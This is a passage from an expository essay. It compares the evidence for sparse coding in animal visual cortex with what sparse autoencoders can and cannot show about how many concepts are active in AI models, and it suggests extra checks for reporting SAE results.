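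This reply preserves the idea that the adult visual cortex has a sparse code, since a network can reach one from a sparser or a denser starting state. But it leaves the developmental prediction without support. If the trend depends on the starting state, then rising sparseness in ferrets would not have been evidence for sparse coding either. The models also don't predict the final level of sparseness, because the modeller sets it. The reply explains the ferret data only if the cortex of a newly sighted ferret is sparser than its final level, and Zylberberg and DeWeese give no independent evidence of that. They accept that increasing correlations between neurons are a problem for the argument from redundancy.

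Visual experience can also make responses sparser in at least one respect. In *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014) showed films to anaesthetised mice and measured how much a V1 neuron's lifetime sparseness rose when the film extended beyond its receptive field into the surrounding area. The rise was 3.0% in mice whose eyes had opened one to five days earlier and 7.5% in mice with at least 18 days of visual experience. In the older mice, a scrambled film in the surrounding area, with the same contrast but no edges or contours, raised sparseness by only 3.7%. Neither the young mice nor older mice raised without visual input showed this difference between natural and scrambled surroundings.

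These percentages measure only how much the surrounding area adds to sparseness, so the mouse cortex could develop this effect and still become less sparse overall with age, as the ferret cortex did.

### Anaesthesia and explaining away

The prediction about anaesthesia comes from an effect called explaining away. Berkes and colleagues illustrate it with two units, whose values *x*₁ and *x*₂ have to account for a single input *y*:

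*y* = *x*₁ + 1.3 *x*₂ + noise

Suppose that *y* is 2. The first unit could account for it alone, with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 0, or the second could, with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1.54. Infinitely many mixtures would also work, such as *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 1, and nothing in the input favours one solution over another. A sparse coding model assumes in advance that most values are near zero and a few are large, so it gives the highest probability to the two solutions with only one active unit. Once one unit accounts for the input, the other doesn't need to be active.

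This only works if the units affect each other. In the network that Berkes and colleagues derived, each unit receives a signal from the image, and units with overlapping patterns inhibit each other. Without this inhibition, each unit would account for the whole input by itself, so *x*₁ would be about 2 and *x*₂ about 1.54, which together correspond to an input of 4. With both units active, the code would be denser as well as wrong. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their trained model, all their measures of sparseness fell.

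Berkes and colleagues used anaesthesia to weaken the corresponding connections in real brains. Earlier studies had suggested that low doses of the anaesthetic isoflurane disrupt signals within the cortex but leave most of its visual input intact. They recorded 39 units in the V1 of three rats, awake and at four levels of anaesthesia, while the rats watched a film of a walk in the woods. Sparseness rose with the dose, so the connections that anaesthesia disrupts seem to make the awake code denser. Zylberberg and DeWeese do not explain this result in their reply, and they list differences between awake and anaesthetised activity as a possible further challenge to sparse coding.

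However, anaesthesia may change more than the connections within the cortex. Berkes and colleagues tested the visual input with a flashing screen. Under anaesthesia, the response and the background noise both weakened, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues, 2023) later reported a median baseline rate of 20 spikes per second in the nerve fibres leaving the eyes of awake mice, but only 2 under isoflurane. If rats are similar, anaesthesia greatly reduces the cortex's input. Some of the increase in sparseness could then have come from lower baseline rates, which raise the Treves-Rolls index.

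The short time windows could have had a similar effect. Berkes and colleagues counted the rats' spikes in windows of 25 milliseconds. If a neuron fires at random, regardless of the film, with an average of *m* spikes per window, its lifetime index over many single windows is about 1/(1 + *m*). The index is then 0.67 at 20 spikes per second (*m* = 0.5) and 0.83 at 8 spikes per second (*m* = 0.2). Anaesthesia lowered the rats' firing rates, which would tend to raise their scores even if the neurons' selectivity stayed the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the awake cortex does not minimise firing, but weaker evidence about whether its neurons compete to explain an image.

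Berkes and colleagues still considered efficient coding the most plausible account of the retina, which has to send its signals through the narrow optic nerve. But Boissonnet and colleagues found that retinas in awake animals conveyed only about 0.3 bits per spike, compared with 2.3 in retinas removed from the eye. They conclude that the retina may use a dense code in awake animals. A simple decoder also needed fewer cells to reconstruct a flickering light from the awake animals' responses than from those of the removed retinas, so the extra spikes may be useful.

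### Active and quiet wakefulness

Sparseness can also depend on what an awake animal is doing. Froudarakis, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates read-out of natural scenes*, showed mice natural films and scrambled versions without edges and contours. In anaesthetised mice, the natural films raised the median population index from 0.21 to 0.26 with almost no change in the average firing rate, and scenes became easier to distinguish using the neurons' responses. The same happened in awake mice that were running or moving their whiskers, but not in awake mice that were sitting still. If rats are similar, the comparison by Berkes and colleagues may have depended on how active their awake rats were.

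In macaques too, *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports higher lifetime sparseness when the animals moved their eyes around an image than when the image first appeared. In 2026, Parajuli, Franch and Dragoi recorded wirelessly from V4 and part of the prefrontal cortex in freely moving macaques. They found that very sparse neurons contributed more to encoding what the animals looked at during active than passive wakefulness, and they conclude that sparsification is a general principle of cortical coding. But a population can contain some very sparse and informative neurons without being as sparse as possible overall.

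Froudarakis and colleagues say their data are not evidence for sparse coding as such, because the absolute sparseness scores depend on the time window and the imaging method. Their results suggest that somewhat sparser responses can make natural scenes easier to distinguish, which is a much weaker claim than that the cortex maximises sparseness. An index of 0.26 is also well below 0.5, the value for an exponential distribution.

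Comparing species may be a better test of efficient coding than following one species as it develops. Alreja and colleagues used a model to predict that species with more excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one should have sparser responses. The ratio is between 5.7 and 9 in mice, but only slightly above 4 in monkeys and cats. They reanalysed existing V1 recordings and found that mice did have sparser responses to natural films. This supports the model, though mice differ from monkeys and cats in many other ways, and the recordings included only two or three macaques and one cat.

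### When the same neurons dominate every response

Researchers who treat a high population sparseness score as a sign of efficient coding also assume that different stimuli activate different neurons. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) question this assumption in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*. They simulated two populations of 100 neurons, one in which the assumption held and one in which the same neurons always responded most strongly, much like the single neuron that outfired 99 others in the earlier example. Both populations had a population kurtosis of about 1.7.

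The pseudosparseness index can distinguish them. It is the correlation between all the neurons' responses to one stimulus and their responses to another, averaged over all pairs of stimuli. The index is 0 for the first simulated population and 1 for the second. The same check works for SAE codes, where latents that are active on every input would raise the index.

Lehky and colleagues calculated the index for 15 sets of recordings from 11 macaques, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. The table shows 12 of these sets. The other three were recorded in V1 with gratings or other artificial patterns and gave values between 0.59 and 0.78.

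| Brain area | Stimuli | Pseudosparseness |
|---|---|---|
| V1, two monkeys | 540 natural images | 0.78 and 0.67 |
| V2 | 8 gratings | 0.70 |
| MT, which processes motion | 200 film clips | 0.62 |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 110 objects | 0.64 |
| Perirhinal cortex, involved in object memory | 110 objects | 0.81 |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 8 shapes; 8 locations | 0.82; 0.94 |
| Lateral intraparietal area, involved in spatial attention | 8 shapes; 8 locations | 0.98; 0.59 |
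| Frontal eye field, which helps control gaze | 8 shapes; 8 locations | 0.97; 0.94 |

The highest values come from experiments with only eight stimuli, and a narrow range of stimuli tends to raise the index. But V1 reached 0.78 with 540 natural images, so a narrow range cannot be the whole explanation. Across the neurons in that monkey, average responses to natural images and to gratings had a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that the neurons' average rates reflect fixed properties of the cells more than the content of the images.

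Population kurtosis was also sensitive to the number of neurons. For natural images, it was about 3.0 in a population of 66 V1 neurons but −0.6 in populations of 10. The first value suggests a sparser response than a bell curve, and the second a less sparse one. The 66 neurons were recorded in one session, while the groups of 10 combined neurons from different sessions. This did not explain the difference, because random groups of 10 from the single session gave similar scores to the combined groups. Pseudosparseness changed much less with population size.

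### A sparse code with uneven baselines

Lehky and colleagues built a model to find out what makes pseudosparseness so high. Each neuron in the model has a preferred stimulus and a baseline firing rate. Differences in baseline rate between neurons mattered most. The index fell from 0.74 with varied baselines to 0.33 when all neurons had the same baseline, and it fell further when the stimuli covered a wider range.

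A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each neuron's response is the sum of a fixed rate of its own and a part that depends on the stimulus, and that the second part is unrelated across neurons and stimuli. The pseudosparseness index is then approximately

*V*(fixed) / [*V*(fixed) + *V*(stimulus)]

where *V* is the variance of each part across the neurons. An index of 0.78 would mean that about 78% of the differences between neurons' responses to an image are the same for every image.

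But the remaining 22% could still be a very sparse code. For example, 1,000 neurons might have fixed rates with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, and each image might add 30 spikes per second to a different random set of 5 neurons. The fixed variance is then 25 and the stimulus variance about 4.5, so the index is about 0.85, even though each image changes the firing of only 0.5% of the neurons. High pseudosparseness therefore shows that a population score based on raw firing rates can be misleading, but it doesn't show that the image-dependent part of the response is dense.

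Lehky and colleagues argue that a population with high pseudosparseness carries much less information than a sparse code would. This is clearly true at an index of 1, where responses to different stimuli differ at most in overall scale. It is less clear at lower values, because adding a constant to each neuron's rate removes no information unless it also adds noise. A later neuron could cancel the constant by adjusting its threshold. Lehky and colleagues object to removing these constants before the analysis, because correcting each neuron separately makes the index artificially low. Whether to remove them, like whether to subtract spontaneous firing, depends on whether the question is how much energy the cortex uses or which neurons an image activates.

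Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Lehky and colleagues, but some earlier results avoid the problem. Tang and colleagues counted the neurons firing above half of their own peak, so a neuron with a constant firing rate would make the code look denser, not sparser. A few neurons that dominate every response would also not easily explain the small overlap that Yoshida and Ohki found between the groups of mouse cells responding to different images.

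Froudarakis and colleagues found a correlation between neurons, instead of between stimuli, that may be harder to reconcile with sparse coding. Across pairs of neurons, the median correlation between their average responses over the course of a natural film was 0.47. Fixed differences in firing rate cannot explain this, because adding a constant to a neuron's responses doesn't change how they rise and fall. If the figure is accurate, many neurons tend to respond to the same scenes. But Froudarakis and colleagues warn that the animal's heartbeat and breathing can affect the brightness of many cells at once, which would make their responses look more alike than they are.

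### Neurons that electrodes miss

Recording methods that favour active cells usually make a code look denser than it is. Suppose an image activates 10 out of 100 cells, and 50 of the remaining 90 hardly ever fire. A researcher who finds cells by their spikes may miss those 50 and conclude that 20% of cells respond instead of 10%. Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) say in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies* that traditional single-cell recordings favoured highly responsive cells. Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, review newer methods that avoid this bias and report that a minority of neurons produce most of the spikes.

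Including the cells that electrodes miss would raise measured population sparseness, but the code may not be more selective. A cell that never fires raises the score for every image without helping to distinguish any of them. If the same minority of cells produces most of the spikes for every image, the population is pseudosparse. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, lists a small, unchanging group of active cells as one possible cause of apparently sparse activity, along with anaesthesia and responses that vary from trial to trial. Correcting for electrode bias therefore makes it more important to know which neurons respond to each image, not only how many.

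The type of cell may matter too. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* suggests that natural scenes may make only excitatory cells respond more sparsely, since another study found that inhibitory cells respond less sparsely. A recording that mixes both cell types could hide the changes in each.

### Whether sparser would be better

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, doubt the experimental evidence for sparse coding and whether sparseness is useful to measure. They also challenge what they describe as a near-consensus that sparse codes have only advantages. The most serious drawback, in their view, is that sparse codes generalise less well. They argue that the brain doesn't need a very sparse code to learn quickly or store many memories, because inhibitory neurons and silent synapses (connections that don't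 normally transmit signals) can provide the same benefits.

In Lund University's *Researchers question what happens in the brain when we think*, Jörntell makes the stronger claim that a brain with sparse coding could not generalise at all and could learn only exactly what happened on a particular occasion. This goes too far, since even the sparse responses of a fruit fly's Kenyon cells overlap enough to help the fly treat similar odours alike.

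The milder claim about a trade-off fits Xie and colleagues' cerebellum model well. The visual cortex has to tell similar images apart but also recognise what they have in common, so maximum sparseness would probably be a poor goal for it.

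## What dictionary learning assumes and what neuron counts can say about it

Brain recordings describe neurons, but a sparse autoencoder looks for directions in activation space. Comparing them requires an exact statement of what the SAE assumes. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give one for an activation vector with *d* entries. The linear representation hypothesis holds if the vector is a weighted sum of unit-length directions from a dictionary of size *m*, under three conditions:

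- There are many more directions than dimensions (*m* is much larger than *d*).
- The directions are nearly orthogonal. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The largest overlap in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is the dictionary's coherence, *μ*, and it must be small.
- At most *k* directions have a nonzero weight on any input, and *k* is much smaller than *m*.

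Fel and colleagues applied this to DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures that represents each patch with 768 numbers. Their SAE used a dictionary of 32,000 directions, with 8 active per patch, and reproduced over 88% of the variance. This shows that eight directions per patch capture most of the variance, but it does not establish that a patch contains eight concepts, because they fixed the 8 before training.

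### Why only a few concepts can be active

The condition on *k* is necessary because overlapping directions interfere. Projecting a representation onto a concept's direction gives that concept's value plus an error from every other active concept, equal to the other concept's value times the overlap between the two directions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. If eight concepts are active with a value of 1 each, the other seven typically add a total error of about 0.1. With 200 active concepts the error is about 0.5, and with 768 it is about 1, as large as the value itself.

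These figures assume that positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider the worst case, in which all the errors add up. If *k* concepts are active at once, keeping every overlap below *ε*/*k* keeps the total error below *ε*. Halving the overlap between random directions takes four times as many dimensions, so the number of dimensions required grows roughly with *k*² but only with the logarithm of *m*, the number of concepts stored. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of directions does much better, even if the network reads a concept along a different direction from the one that stores it.

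More powerful decoders need fewer dimensions. If a decoder can search for the sparsest code that explains the vector, the number of dimensions required grows only as *k* log(*m*/*k*). An SAE's encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum instead of searching, so it could miss concepts that a search would find.

Sparsity is only necessary if a layer with *d* dimensions stores more than *d* concepts. With *d* or fewer, the concepts' directions can all be perpendicular, so any number of concepts can be active without interference.

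### When a sparse code is unique

Knowing the dictionary may not be enough to tell how many concepts are active. Suppose a plane contains three concept directions, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The point (1, 1) can be described with two active concepts, as the sum of the unit vectors at 0 and 90 degrees, or with one, as about 1.41 times the unit vector at 45 degrees.

A classical theorem states when this cannot happen. A code with *k* active entries is the only one that sparse if

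*k* < (1 + 1/*μ*) / 2

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, attribute this kind of uniqueness result to Donoho and Elad. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the same condition in the form *μ* < 1/(2*k* − 1). If two different codes with *k* entries each produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero. The condition rules this out, because fewer than 1 + 1/*μ* directions overlap too little to cancel out. In the plane with three directions, *μ* is 0.71 and the bound on *k* is 1.2, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with a single active concept.

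For dictionaries of realistic size, the bound allows few active concepts. Any 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.036, so the theorem can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active concepts. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.2, which lowers the limit to two. Recovery often works well beyond the bound, because the theorem covers even the least favourable combinations of concepts. But the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for SAEs with dozens or hundreds of active latents.

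In practice the dictionary is unknown too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that it is unique in a fairly strong sense if the hypothesis is exactly true and the inputs are varied enough. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every input must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. In their example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, that person would then need the word for the pair plus another meaning "no pavement", so separate words are better.

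Their theory also predicts that small SAEs learn the most common concepts and that larger ones learn them too. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger SAEs, up to size 131,072. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This agreement is better evidence for the hypothesis than a low L0, since nothing in the training forces separate SAEs to agree. But it doesn't measure *k*, which the researchers still have to choose, and some of it could come from regularities in the text that any network would preserve.

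### One active concept and four active units

None of the three conditions mentions units. To see what this implies, take four concepts with values *c*₁ to *c*₄ and four units that combine them as follows:

*u*₁ = ½ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄)
*u*₂ = ½ (*c*₁ − *c*₂ + *c*₃ − *c*₄)
*u*₃ = ½ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ − *c*₃ − *c*₄)
*u*₄ = ½ (*c*₁ − *c*₂ − *c*₃ + *c*₄)

The plus and minus signs form a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose columns are all perpendicular. The mixing loses no information, because applying the same formulas to the units gives back the concepts.

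| Concept values | Unit activations | Population index of the concepts | Population index of the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

One active concept drives all four units equally, while four equally active concepts drive only one unit. The number of active units therefore does not show whether few concepts are active.

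The example has as many concepts as dimensions, but the point also holds for larger dictionaries. Rotating every activation vector and every dictionary direction together preserves the overlaps between directions and the weights on them. If the three conditions hold before the rotation, they also hold after it with the same *k*, even though the share of active units may be very different.

### When a count of neurons would matter

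A count of active neurons is evidence about concepts only if something makes neurons correspond to concepts. Brains have at least three features that might do this.

Firing rates cannot be negative. In the Hadamard example, the second concept lowers two units, which neurons can do only from a baseline rate above zero. Without baselines, every concept's direction would consist of zeros and positive numbers. Two such directions are perpendicular only if they share no neurons, since products of positive numbers can't cancel. More active perpendicular concepts would then mean more active neurons. But the neurons that Karantzas and colleagues described in macaque visual cortex do have raised baselines, and they signal by firing both above and below them.

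Spikes also use energy. If each active concept has a value of 1, giving every concept its own neuron takes 1 unit of activity when one concept is active and 4 when all four are. The Hadamard code takes 2 units in both cases. Aligning neurons with concepts therefore saves energy only if few concepts are active at once. If brains were known to minimise firing, sparse neural activity would be a sign of sparse concepts, but responses are denser in awake rats than in anaesthetised ones, which counts against that premise.

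Wiring could have a similar effect. A neuron that reads one concept needs one connection if the concept has its own neuron, but four in the Hadamard code. Connections take up space in a brain, whereas a standard transformer layer multiplies by a full weight matrix with either code. Transformer layers with a ReLU do have non-negative activations, so the argument from firing rates could apply there.

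Even if neurons did correspond to concepts, a percentage of active neurons would not give a value for *k*. In a brain area with 200 million neurons, 0.5% would be a million neurons. Converting that to a number of concepts would require knowing how many neurons each concept uses, which for place cells was 50 for a single position.

### L0 is a setting

Neuron counts reveal little about concepts, and a low count of active SAE latents is no evidence that few concepts are active. Latents are meant to stand for concepts, but researchers choose how many are active. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs. In ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a threshold that it must exceed, researchers control the number of active latents (L0) through the strength of a penalty. Fel and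 colleagues chose 8 active latents, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried values from 80 to 320.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied how setting the wrong L0 affects an SAE. They generated activation vectors from five known concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then initialized another SAE with the correct directions but gave it an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from them. One concept tended to occur together with each of the others, and the latents for the others absorbed some of its direction. When they made that concept tend to occur without the others, those latents absorbed some of the opposite direction.

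When the SAE can't use enough latents to represent every concept present, it lowers its average error by mixing concepts that are likely to occur together into each latent. In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct dictionary, also restricted to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

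In a real model the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to estimate it from the average overlap between dictionary directions. In their synthetic data this overlap was lowest at the true L0, because latents that absorb the same concepts point in more similar directions. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small language models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is probably too low if this method is right.

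This is one of the few attempts to estimate *k* from the data, but the estimate is uncertain. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to improve while others got worse, so a single L0 may not suit them all. The method also assumes the hypothesis is true. If some concepts are not directions, the best L0 may not equal the number of active concepts.

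An L0 of 200 in these dictionaries of 32,768 latents means that 0.6% of the latents are active, close to the 0.49% and 0.42% of macaque neurons that Tang and colleagues found responding above half of their peak. The similarity is a coincidence, since the same L0 in a dictionary twice as large would give 0.3%.

JumpReLU SAEs might make it possible to measure L0 instead of setting it. In the synthetic data, a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to the true value of 11. If the same happened in a language model, the resulting L0 would be evidence about the model. But the synthetic concepts were perpendicular directions, so this was a favourable test.

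### SAEs on random networks

Researchers often defend an SAE by showing that its latents are interpretable. In a common test, a language model describes a latent based on text that activates it, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores fell to near chance when random noise replaced the input for each token, so that the same token no longer had a consistent vector.

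A random network can seem to contain sparse concepts, perhaps because it can preserve the sparseness of its input without having learned anything. Text is sparse in that each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. If a vector is a sum of three directions out of many, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of three new directions. A random network may even add sparseness. SAEs needed less activity to reconstruct word vectors after the vectors had passed through a small random network, and the same was true of Gaussian noise.

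Training makes a difference that the average score doesn't reflect. Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Trained networks also scored clearly better in some other experiments, including those of Bricken and colleagues on one-layer language models and a study of chess-playing networks. So SAEs may still find something the network learned, but a good interpretability score alone doesn't show that they have.

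### SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first checked whether SAEs could recover known concepts, using synthetic 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 concepts, with an average of 20 active per vector. They gave each SAE the correct size and L0. When all concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common concepts.

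This was a very hard test. With 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.44 of a concept's value, whereas with 160 active concepts in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be only about 0.26. But TopK's success shows that the easier version was solvable, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

The main experiment used SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version the decoder was frozen, so the dictionary directions were random. In another the encoder was frozen, so what activated each latent was largely random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could change during training, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single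 latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
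| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure in Korznikov and colleagues' table, so the table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baselines match. The frozen decoder is nearly as good at probing but much worse at editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across two layers of Gemma and one layer of another model, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

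The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. This leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02 in magnitude. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, but it still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen perpendicular direction.

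The baselines are still a useful warning, because some of the 73,728 latents will predict almost any given concept by chance. A probing accuracy of 0.7 therefore means little without a random dictionary for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs as such. Consistent with this, Chiaburu and colleagues found that in image models the usual measures of SAE quality correlated neither with one another nor with an interpretability score they had checked against human judgements.

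### What each design can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE's design also limits which concepts it can find. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents active, which lets it separate concepts that lie at different angles, but it uses the same number of latents for each concept.

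Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits with clusters of points, treating each cluster as a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inseparable one. A new design called SpaDE, which uses distances to learned reference points instead of weighted sums, scored 1 for both.

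Another experiment shows why L0 may not measure the number of concepts. Each data point belonged to exactly one of five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, so only one concept was present. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE's error for a cluster could fall below 20% of the variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so describing one concept well could take more than 126 active latents. L0 varied by cluster in the other designs, and with one choice of settings, SpaDE's L0 almost equalled the cluster's number of dimensions.

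The mathematics allows us to count a cluster with 126 dimensions as 126 concepts, but the number of active concepts then depends on how we define a concept, not on a measurement. Real activations show some of the same variety in dimension. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, different parts of speech took up different numbers of dimensions, and a TopK SAE needed a different *k* to describe each one well.

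Hindupur and colleagues considered only mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not present SpaDE as the best design for every case. SpaDE may split a concept into overly narrow latents if its code is too sparse. In a related defence of SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues argue that some apparent failures, such as dictionaries that change from one training run to the next, may arise because concepts lie on curved manifolds, which different sets of directions can describe equally well.

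### Three checks from neuroscience

Neuroscientists' problems with sparseness scores suggest three figures that researchers could report for any SAE in addition to its mean L0.

One check is how L0 varies between inputs. A mean L0 of 10 might come from 10 active latents on every input, or from 1 on 90% of inputs and 91 on the rest. In the second case, the inputs with 91 active latents may contain many concepts, or one concept with many dimensions. This check requires an SAE whose L0 can vary, unlike a TopK SAE, which has the same L0 on every input.

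A report should also give the spread of firing frequencies. In the earlier example of an SAE with 1,000 latents and a mean L0 of 10, five latents were active on every input, so half of the active latents in a typical code did not help identify the input. A histogram of frequencies would reveal these latents. The frequencies depend on the text or images the researcher chose, so the report should describe that data too.

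The remaining check is the average correlation between the codes for different inputs, which is the pseudosparseness index applied to latents. Unlike frequencies, it depends on how strongly each latent is active. In the example with five permanent latents, the correlation is about 0.5 if all active latents have the same value, 0.99 if the permanent latents are ten times as strong as the others, and about 0.01 if they are a tenth as strong. As with baseline firing rates, it helps to recompute the correlation after subtracting each latent's mean, because the SAE's constant offset could replace a latent that never changes.

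An SAE can pass all three checks and still have a misleading L0. Suppose 1,000 latents form 100 fixed groups of ten, and each input activates one group. L0 is 10 on every input, every latent fires on 1% of inputs, and the average correlation between codes is close to zero. But the ten latents in a group always fire together, so they could all belong to one concept. To find such groups, a researcher has to compare latents with one another across inputs.

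## Frequently active features in language, sound, protein and weather models

The assumption that few concepts are active at once suits text well. Most words and topics are absent from any sentence, and a word is either present or not. If the concepts in a language model resemble words, an SAE trained on it should have a few common latents and many rare ones.

### Latents that behave like words

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in retrievers, which are models that turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can match questions with documents. Their SAEs had 32,768 latents, 16 of them active on each token. Over a large collection of passages, the latents' frequencies approximately followed Zipf's law, which says that the *r*-th most common word in natural language appears about 1/*r* times as often as the most common one. The main exception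 was a group of extremely frequent latents. Below that group, frequencies fell less steeply than they do for words.

The latents could not have followed the 1/*r* law exactly. Each position in a text holds one word but activates 16 latents, so the latents' firing frequencies add up to 16 instead of 1. Under the exact law, the most common latent would have to fire on about 146% of tokens.

Clavié and colleagues also used the latents as search terms. For two of three retrievers, this worked better than comparing the original vectors. Deleting the most frequent 1% of latents lowered search quality by only 1.0%, but deleting the top 10% lowered it by 8.3%. The most frequent latents may still carry information that search doesn't use, just as the word "the" barely helps tell documents apart but matters for grammar.

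A language model for radiology had a similar spread of frequencies. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that very few latents fired on almost all of the 500,000 sampled tokens. One of the most interpretable latents, for a raised diaphragm on one side, fired on only 159 of them, but across all latents, frequency did not correlate with interpretability.

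### Why dense latents come back

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether frequently active latents reflect something in the language model or are a by-product of training the SAE. Earlier work had found latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun and colleagues called a latent dense if it fired on more than 10%, and mainly studied SAEs with about 16,000 latents on each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their figures imply that the last layer has about 100 dense latents, which make up only 0.6% of the dictionary but must contribute at least 10 to the average L0.

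In the main experiment, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. When they removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training did not eliminate them either.

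Dense latents therefore depend on the activations and are not an automatic result of SAE training. But the experiment doesn't show that each dense latent is a concept. The control matched the number of latents but not the variance they carried, and SAE training might assign frequently active latents to a high-variance subspace even if it held a mixture of many rare concepts. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind.

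### Two latents for one axis

Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. For each latent, Sun and colleagues looked for another whose encoder and decoder directions both pointed the opposite way. They scored each pair by multiplying the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, so two similarities of −0.95 give a score of about 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different design.

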